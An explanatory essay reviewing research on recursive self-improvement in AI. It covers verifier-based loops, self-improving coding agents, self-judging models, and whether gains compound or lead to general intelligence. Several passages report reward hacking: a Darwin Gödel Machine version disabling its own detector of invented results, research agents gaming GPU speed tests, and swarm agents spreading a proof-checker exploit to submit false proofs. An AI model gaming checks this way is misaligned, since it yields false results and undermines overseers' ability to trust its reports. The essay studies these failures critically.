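Researchers have built many systems that improve themselves, mostly on tasks whose results a machine can check. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 such systems and found that 69% used a test suite, an answer key or another automatic target to evaluate their changes. Systems with exact checks have made large gains, while those scored on benchmarks have made real but uneven ones. When a model evaluates its own work, gains tend to fade within a few rounds. No experiment has clearly shown a system getting better and better at improving itself.

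### Exact verifiers

AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017), is still the clearest success. Its neural network suggested moves for a given position and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search selected and the results of the finished games, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

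After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the Go program AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days and beat the strongest earlier version by 89 games to 11. Progress was fastest at the start and much slower by the end. Even then, the network without search was about 2,100 rating points weaker than the full program, so it could still learn from the search. People supplied the rules, the network design, the search method and the learning procedure, and none of these changed during training.

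AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve computer programs (Novikov et al., 2025). The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. People choose the problem and write the evaluator. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

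AlphaEvolve, a system based on Gemini, made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. This is a real feedback loop, but AlphaEvolve's developers called such gains moderate and said that each cycle took months.

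OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 shows how much AI agents can achieve with plentiful compute and an exact verifier. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. A computer then checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. The human contribution is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. Either way, the run proved a theorem but did not produce a better AI system.

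### Whether checkable rewards add ability

Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming relies on fairly accurate checks, such as answer keys and software tests. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If it only adds reliability, a self-improvement loop built on it will stop producing gains once the model solves those problems consistently.

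Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually solved more.

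A simple example shows how the original model can overtake the trained one when both get more attempts. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model solves 70% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the original model scores 1% and the trained model 70%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves about 92%, while the trained model still solves 70%. Training has made the model far more useful but has also narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

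Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. This matters when the model gets hundreds of attempts. The answers in one popular mathematics test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained model kept its lead on that test even with 1,024 attempts.

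Researchers at Nvidia objected that earlier training runs had been too short and had covered too few kinds of problem. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model almost always succeeded. Gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original model already handled well, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

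*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) made the early experiments harder to interpret. It trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and the model's score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other developers. Much of the Qwen model's gain therefore came from habits it had picked up in pretraining, and many of the papers in the dispute had used Qwen models.

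The best explanation of the disagreement comes from models trained from scratch on artificial problems, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported that reinforcement learning added new ability in such models when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. It added little when the problems were too easy or far too hard. Both sides can therefore be right about their own experiments. This means a self-improving system needs a continuing supply of problems of the right difficulty as well as a reliable answer key. In most of these studies, people supplied the problems.

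### Benchmarks as verifiers

An agent can become good at a benchmark without becoming equally good at the work the benchmark represents. The best-known experiment in self-improvement against a benchmark is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with programming tests. A coding agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a change and edits its own code, and the new agent then takes the tests. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. Any archived version can be the parent of the next agent, so the system can return to a weaker version whose descendants turn out to perform better.

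The language model stayed frozen, so the agent changed only its scaffolding. After 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts and having a model choose among them. It performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had built for SWE-bench, but worse than the best commercial ones. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. People chose the tests and the rules for selecting parent agents.

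The changes also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The agent had evidently found generally useful tools, not just workarounds for one model's quirks.

Several successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's failures on different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before deciding what to change.

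These systems gain much less on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the changes:

| System | Chosen by results on | Gain there (points) | Gain on other benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench | +30.0 | Polyglot +14.7 |
| Darwin | Polyglot | +16.5 | SWE-bench +4.5 |
| Huxley | Polyglot | +27.1 | SWE-bench Pro −3.4, Multilingual +1.6 |
| Mendel | Polyglot | +42.4 | SWE-bench Pro +10.0, Multilingual +13.3 |

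The Huxley system gained 27 points on its own benchmark and almost nothing elsewhere. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses harder problems in larger codebases, its score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. The Mendel system kept between a quarter and a third of its gain on new tasks. The ranking of the two is uncertain because Mendel's developers ran both systems, and the figures come from few runs on small sets of tasks. On a 60-task test, a 5-point lead is a difference of three tasks. The loss of most of the gain on new tasks is better supported, because it appears in every experiment in the table, though much less strongly in the first.

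*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design that Weco AI, which makes research agents, tried on its own product. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program, such as one that trains a model, using a score it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the rewrite only if it scores better on hidden data. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher score has to come from better use of the money.

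In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. But on two of those benchmarks, the version from step 47 beat the final version, from step 85.

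Most of the useful changes dealt with familiar engineering problems. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The improved agent kept several approaches going and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. It also acquired a rule for avoiding lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues found that the rule had never changed a choice, so automatic improvement can evidently accumulate useless parts along with useful ones.

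*RSIGym* (2026), which describes an environment for experiments on self-improvement, reports one run in which an agent improved some scaffolding and another in which an agent failed to improve a model itself. In the first, the agent raised its score on 89 computer tasks from 30% to 41%. The number of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 15 to 26, but the number solved at least once rose only from 41 to 48, so much of the gain was in reliability. In the second, the agent created practice tasks, collected about 2,600 records of attempts and trained nine versions of a model on them, but none beat the model it started with. The agent traced the failure to a formatting mistake that had taught the model not to reason. Most successes in this field leave the model unchanged, though one failed run doesn't show that agents can't train better models.

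### Models as their own judges

Yuan and colleagues (2024) carried out the classic experiment in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a few thousand human-written examples of how to answer questions and judge answers. The model then wrote new questions, answered each one several times and scored each answer out of five. Further training taught it to prefer the answers it had scored highest. After two rounds, it beat GPT-4 Turbo in 20.4% of comparisons, up from 9.9%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human preferences 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

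That looks like recursive improvement, since the judge improved along with the writer. But the average answer also more than doubled in length, and the comparisons were judged by another language model; such judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues ended the experiment there, so it could not show whether the gains would last, and the model improved much less at mathematics and logical reasoning. Later in 2024, a follow-up at Meta added a step in which the model judged its own judgements. A smaller Llama model then rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the test that corrects for length, which suggests that longer answers were not the whole explanation.

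Song and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of the generation-verification gap in the same year, and their results help explain why such gains run out. As the gap closed and the models improved at their first attempt, their answers became less varied, and with many attempts allowed they could solve fewer problems than before. Yue and colleagues later found the same narrowing after reinforcement learning, but the models in Song's study had no outside check that might have led them to anything new.

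Later work has mostly confirmed the limits. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying. They also describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which asking a model to revise its draft improved style and fluency much more than faithfulness to the original. A reader who knew only the target language would probably have judged the revisions a success. Chen and colleagues observe that nearly all new systems use some external signal, such as the results of running code or looking up facts.

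Adding judges of the same kind does not help much either. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, tested 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 tasks and found 23 tasks on which most of the agents failed. A vote among such agents would fail on those tasks too. Choosing the best of their answers reaches the best single agent's limit sooner but does not raise that limit.

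### Scores that rise without real progress

A self-improvement loop can show steady gains even if none of its changes work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose a loop tests 99 useless changes, each test has some random error, and the loop accepts any change that sets a new record. It will accept 4.2 changes on average, and its score will never go down. The final score will show an average gain of 2.5 times the typical error of a single test.

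AIDE²'s main run accepted seven rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what chance would produce, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that the loop works. The rise in the score from 0.703 to 0.778 could also be luck if the typical error were about 0.03. The chance calculation can't show that the gains were false, because it assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true in practice. The four outside benchmarks are better evidence, because luck in the original selection would not have helped on them.

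Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks that hadn't been used to make any choices, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results. An AI assistant did much of the first reading and made a fair number of mistakes. In a sample checked by people, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. In one set of experiments they describe, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were accepted wrongly, and a stricter acceptance rule reduced this to zero.

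Some loops fail because the judge has a consistent bias. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model trained against its own judge got more and more answers accepted while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the false answers too, so adding one of them would not have exposed the problem. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

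Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers asked it to stop inventing the results of tools it had not run, one version got a perfect score by disabling the detection of invented results. The developers found this because they could read the full history of changes.

Self-improvement does not always make reward hacking worse. Srikanth and colleagues tested the AIDE² agents on speeding up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the programs were still faster when used to train a real model. The original agent hacked the test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the agent built by Weco's staff in 39%. Hacking fell even though nobody had selected for honesty, probably because the outer loop used hidden data, so a trick that raised only the visible score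 gave an agent no advantage. The agent even repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited. A rate of 32% would still be far too high for a laboratory without human researchers.

A striking case of a shared failure comes from Google DeepMind. According to the technology site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* in September 2026. They gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 copies of an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the agents to behave like peers at a scientific conference, and let them share what they learned in a common library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, the trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had submitted false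 solutions to every problem still open.

About a quarter of the agents objected without human prompting, by auditing the false proofs, refusing to take part or filing complaints. All 100 agents had the same weights, so the same model could both exploit the flaw and recognise that other copies were exploiting it. This is encouraging for automated oversight, but the complaints did not save the problem set. The shared library, meant to spread good ideas quickly, spread the exploit just as fast. If a company had trained its next model on that library, the model might have learned the trick. This checker was lightweight, so the result is no reason to distrust mature proof checkers, but it does show that a flaw in a verifier's code can let false proofs pass.

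### Whether the gains compound

A series of better agents doesn't show that gains compound, because a fixed improver can also produce one. Studying the series more closely doesn't help, because the improver and the agent it improves change together. An improver may achieve more in round ten because it is better, or because round nine produced an agent that was easier to improve. It may also achieve less simply because few easy changes remain.

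Researchers can use a swap test to check whether a new improver is better than the old one. They give both the same starting agent and the same budget, and compare what each produces. Of the 26 studies in the survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four met this standard. To support the stronger claim that improvements compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that each new improver had a larger advantage than the one before.

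The Darwin Gödel Machine offers partial evidence that a system improves further if the agent making the changes is itself improved. Progress tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, but continued for longer when improved agents made them. Using improved agents therefore helped over the whole run, but the comparison doesn't show how much better they were at making improvements, because the agents being modified soon differed between the two runs.

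Weco ran a swap test on AIDE² and called it an "ignition test". In the main experiment, the staff's agent had proposed every rewrite, so the improver never changed. The test gave that job to the improved agent from step 47 and compared it with the staff's agent over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell whether it was faster, and more runs would have cost too much. The agent had become clearly better at research tasks, but the test didn't show that it had become better at improving research agents.

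The best positive result is in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people determines what kind of change the agent makes. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents improve at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved the improvers to a new field, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze them, so they could change the grader but not themselves.

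In an unfamiliar field, the original and evolved improvers each spent 50 rounds improving the same basic grader. The original reached a median score of 0.0, and the evolved one reached 0.62. Transferring the evolved task agent without its improver raised the score by only 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the improver. The evolved improver had learned to record which changes worked and to keep notes for later rounds.

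However, the original improver was so poor that almost any competent one would have beaten it. The basic grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank when both systems had more time and could keep changing their improvers. After 200 rounds, the system that started with evolved hyperagents scored 0.640 and the one that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier learning saved time but did not clearly raise the final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

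The evidence against compounding is no stronger. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh found that the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero on a public coding benchmark, but the remaining tasks were also fewer and harder. They argue that returns must diminish unless the set of changes available to the agent grows. They proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it.

Almost all of these systems kept the same language model throughout. An AI company that trained a new model in each generation would have more room to improve its system, though each generation would take months and cost far more than Weco's eight-day run. The experiments show one clear step in which a system became better at making improvements, from a very low starting point, but they do not show a second step as large.

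## Whether better AI research leads to general intelligence

Even if gains from self-improvement compound, they may be limited to AI research. Self-improvement is a route to AGI only if those gains carry over to most other cognitive work.

### Which comes first, self-improvement or AGI

Writers who link self-improvement to AGI disagree about the order of events. In the popular version, a system that is not yet general improves itself until it becomes general. *Seed AI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes a program that begins with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its code.

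Yudkowsky, who invented the term "recursive self-improvement", wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that designing an AI to improve itself would bring no benefit until it had some intelligence. True recursive self-improvement would come only after the system had achieved significant general intelligence. Until then, it would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of success from its programmers. This is a fair description of AlphaEvolve, which sped up one routine in the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Today's language models may already have the general intelligence Yudkowsky thought necessary, since pretraining gives them some knowledge of almost every subject.

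*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, treats recursive improvement as one of four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating agents. Developers would have to reach AGI first, and the paper describes a fairly broad consensus that today's basic methods are not enough. The missing abilities include continuing to learn after training and making sound decisions in interactive environments. AI systems short of AGI might help to develop these abilities, so some recursive improvement might come before AGI.

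Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects AGI to come from a new method, with little or no self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become AGI and that someone will eventually discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's. Once that algorithm did anything impressive, superintelligence might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and arrive within two years. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. The system would be excellent at AI research, but only because it could learn almost anything, so the important step, discovering the algorithm, would already have happened.

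Whether gains carry over therefore matters most if self-improvement comes before AGI. But the routes can also combine, because automated laboratories good only at AI research might discover the new method. Byrnes considers this unlikely and compares language models to useful research tools such as software libraries. That comparison has become much less convincing since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof is easier to check than a learning algorithm, but AI systems can clearly contribute more to the search for new ideas than a software library can.

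### The objection from deep learning

Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that would read its own code, find a flaw and fix it. A language model's weights don't come in labelled parts, so the model can't look up the section that does its planning and rewrite it. It could edit the much shorter program that trains it, but it would need another training run to see the effect. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* contains an older version of this point, that it would be harder for neural networks to improve themselves than for an AI system built for the purpose.

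The objection applies to a model that edits itself, but not to one that replaces its developers. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls these "hard" and "easy" self-improvement. In the hard kind, a model changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. In the easy kind, AI systems take over from human researchers and develop other, better systems. The loop then includes the whole laboratory, with its training code, data and tests, and no model has to understand its own weights.

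The researchers at Google DeepMind describe three ways such a loop can work, by analogy with how people became more capable. First, AI systems can write better code and designs, which corresponds to genetic change. Second, they can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions that save later systems effort, as human culture does. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved this way although its design never changed. Third, they can divide up the work. Even with every scientific book to hand, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he also had to farm or hunt for food. The researchers are unsure how much specialisation will matter for AI, because the specialists in today's groups of agents are often the same general model with different instructions.

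This is a good answer to the objection, but it gives up the expectation that improvement will be general. A seed AI that improved its basic reasoning would presumably get better at everything at once. But a laboratory that trains its next model on a million more programming problems gets a model that is better at programming, and then has to find out what else has improved.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

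Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI capability into narrow capability, which finds better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency doesn't depend on broad capability.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If the pass-through is constant, broad capability accelerates along with efficiency. If it changes as efficiency rises, broad capability accelerates only if

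(total elasticity of *Ȧ* to *A*) + (percentage change in the pass-through for each 1% rise in *A*) > 1

In the invented case where the total elasticity is 1.1, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 26%. Suppose the pass-through falls by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency. The sum is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, below the threshold. After the tenfold gain, the pass-through is 63% of what it was, so broad capability grows 21% more slowly than at the start (1.26 × 0.63 = 0.79), and progress in most other skills slows even though AI research is speeding up.

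Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds back its other skills. They acknowledge that the division between these skills is too clean. The skills that improved faster would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Computational chemistry might see breakthroughs while messier fields progress slowly.

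Their best guess is that the pass-through for capability as a whole is roughly constant, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a similar amount each time training compute has grown by the same factor. This is only weak evidence about broad skills, because people mostly write benchmarks for skills that are easy to score.

### Training code, companies and drug trials

Writing faster training code is one of the easiest skills to practise, because a bad idea wastes little computing time and nobody has to review it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a record-pace run takes 95 seconds, so one machine with eight processors could test about 900 changes a day, and a hundred machines could test about 90,000.

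Byrnes's example of what AI cannot yet do is to write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human intervention. A model can read about thousands of companies, but public records leave out much of what the managers knew and many of the options they rejected. To learn from practice, the model needs results. If it takes five years to find out whether a strategy works, 900 companies founded on the same day will provide 900 results after five years, while one machine gets that many from training code in a day. Luck, competitors and the state of the economy will also have affected all the companies' results. Monthly sales give faster feedback, but a system trained to maximise them might do so in ways that ruin the company's reputation.

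AI could choose better drugs to test and design better trials, but it would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme example of medicines to slow ageing, where AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work. Simulation can replace only some of this testing, because living organisms are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods.

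These delays affect what AI can achieve in the world more than whether it can be generally intelligent. Human scientists have to wait for trials too, and AGI only has to match them. AGI depends on how much experience a system needs before its judgement is as good as a person's. A good manager may have run only three or four companies. An AI system that needed a similar amount of experience could get it, but one that needed a thousand times as much for every skill would soon run out of examples.

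### The shortage of data

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion, starting with AI research. People learn research judgement, or how to run a huge computing cluster, largely through experience they never write down. Reed argues that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting enough recordings to begin would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need a huge number of examples of experts at work in every field.

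One reply is that AI can practise in simulated environments, which work like computer games with a score. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that wherever a good simulator exists, more compute produces more data, and that AI coding assistants can help write simulators.

However, somebody has to understand a situation before they can simulate it. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI companies, says that human expertise is the main bottleneck. For example, to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs expert attackers, and there are few to hire. Developers of driverless cars also used simulated practice, but progress took decades because safety limited how quickly they could test on real roads. A simulator for running a company would be even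 harder to build, since it would have to predict customers and competitors, which is much of what the AI is supposed to learn.

AI could also learn on the job. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee does. If it did, a thousand copies working at different companies could pool a thousand years of experience in one year. This would solve much of the data problem without simulators, but companies would have to use the system while it was still learning. Progress in broad skills would then depend on how fast businesses adopted AI as well as on how fast AI research moved.

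The most important reply is that automated research might find algorithms that need much less data. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this will probably happen quickly, because human learning shows that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than the driverless-car company Waymo needed. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the teenager has also spent more than a decade learning how objects and people move, with a brain shaped by evolution. But even counting those years, people learn from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

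A laboratory could automatically check much of the search for an algorithm that learns from fewer examples. It could take a field with plenty of data, train a new algorithm on a small part of the data, and test the result on the rest. If the old method needs a million examples to reach a given score and the new one needs a thousand, no person has to judge which is better. Davidson thinks a small sample of human-made tasks might then be enough to confirm that the algorithm works more generally. Narrow skill at AI research would in this way produce a system that could learn broad skills. Cunningham and colleagues also consider this possible, even if the laboratory was only trying to raise benchmark scores.

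Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at finding fundamentally new methods. A related worry, which the researchers at Google DeepMind call the abstraction barrier, concerns AI trained mainly on human writing. A model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. The barrier matters less for AGI than for superintelligence, since most human work doesn't require inventing a concept as deep as gravity. But it could still prevent an automated laboratory from discovering a new way to learn.

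How much one discovery could achieve also depends on whether general intelligence has a simple core. Byrnes thinks it does, because the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units running more or less the same learning algorithm, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with one unchanged brain design. If AI had a comparable algorithm, nobody would need to develop a separate system for industrial design or for each new robot. In 2002, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view. He described intelligence as many specialised systems that depend on one another, and blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence.

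Language models are some evidence that a simple method can produce general intelligence, since training on one task, predicting text, gave them skills from translation to programming. But they needed an enormous amount of data, so they are much weaker evidence that a simple method can learn as efficiently as a person. If Yudkowsky's earlier view is right, an automated laboratory would have to build general intelligence piece by piece, and some pieces might need data the laboratory didn't have.

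Davidson and Reed agree that AGI will require new discoveries, but disagree mainly about how long they will take. Optimists like Davidson think AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research. Sceptics expect the discoveries to take longer, perhaps five or twenty years.

### Whether skills carry over from checkable work

The data shortage would matter less if practice on checkable problems also improved other skills. Gains do carry over between similar kinds of problem. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find mathematical counterexamples, with a program checking its answers. Its success rate in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, rose from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of the problems used in reinforcement learning came from that field. The model also improved on standard mathematics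 tests that were not part of its training. However, these gains were all in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

A high score in mathematics is not a reliable sign of broader ability. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 publicly available models that were strong at mathematics on other tasks, including science questions, programming, planning, conversation and following instructions. Some models carried their gains over to other fields and some did not. Even within programming, self-improving agents usually kept no more than half of their gains on benchmarks that had not guided the changes.

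*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the most informative experiments, which vary the problems a model practises on separately from the reward it receives. The reward came either from a verifier that checked answers or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Models that practised on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as models that practised on mathematics with a verifier. Skills carried over less well from mathematics to chat. With a verifier, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the model practised on.

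This result weakens the case for trying to reach AGI by training only on problems with exact answers. The experiments used small models that gave a single reply without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to frontier models or to tasks that last for days. A laboratory could also broaden the training by adding open-ended tasks scored by a reward model, though a reward model is much less reliable than a proof checker.
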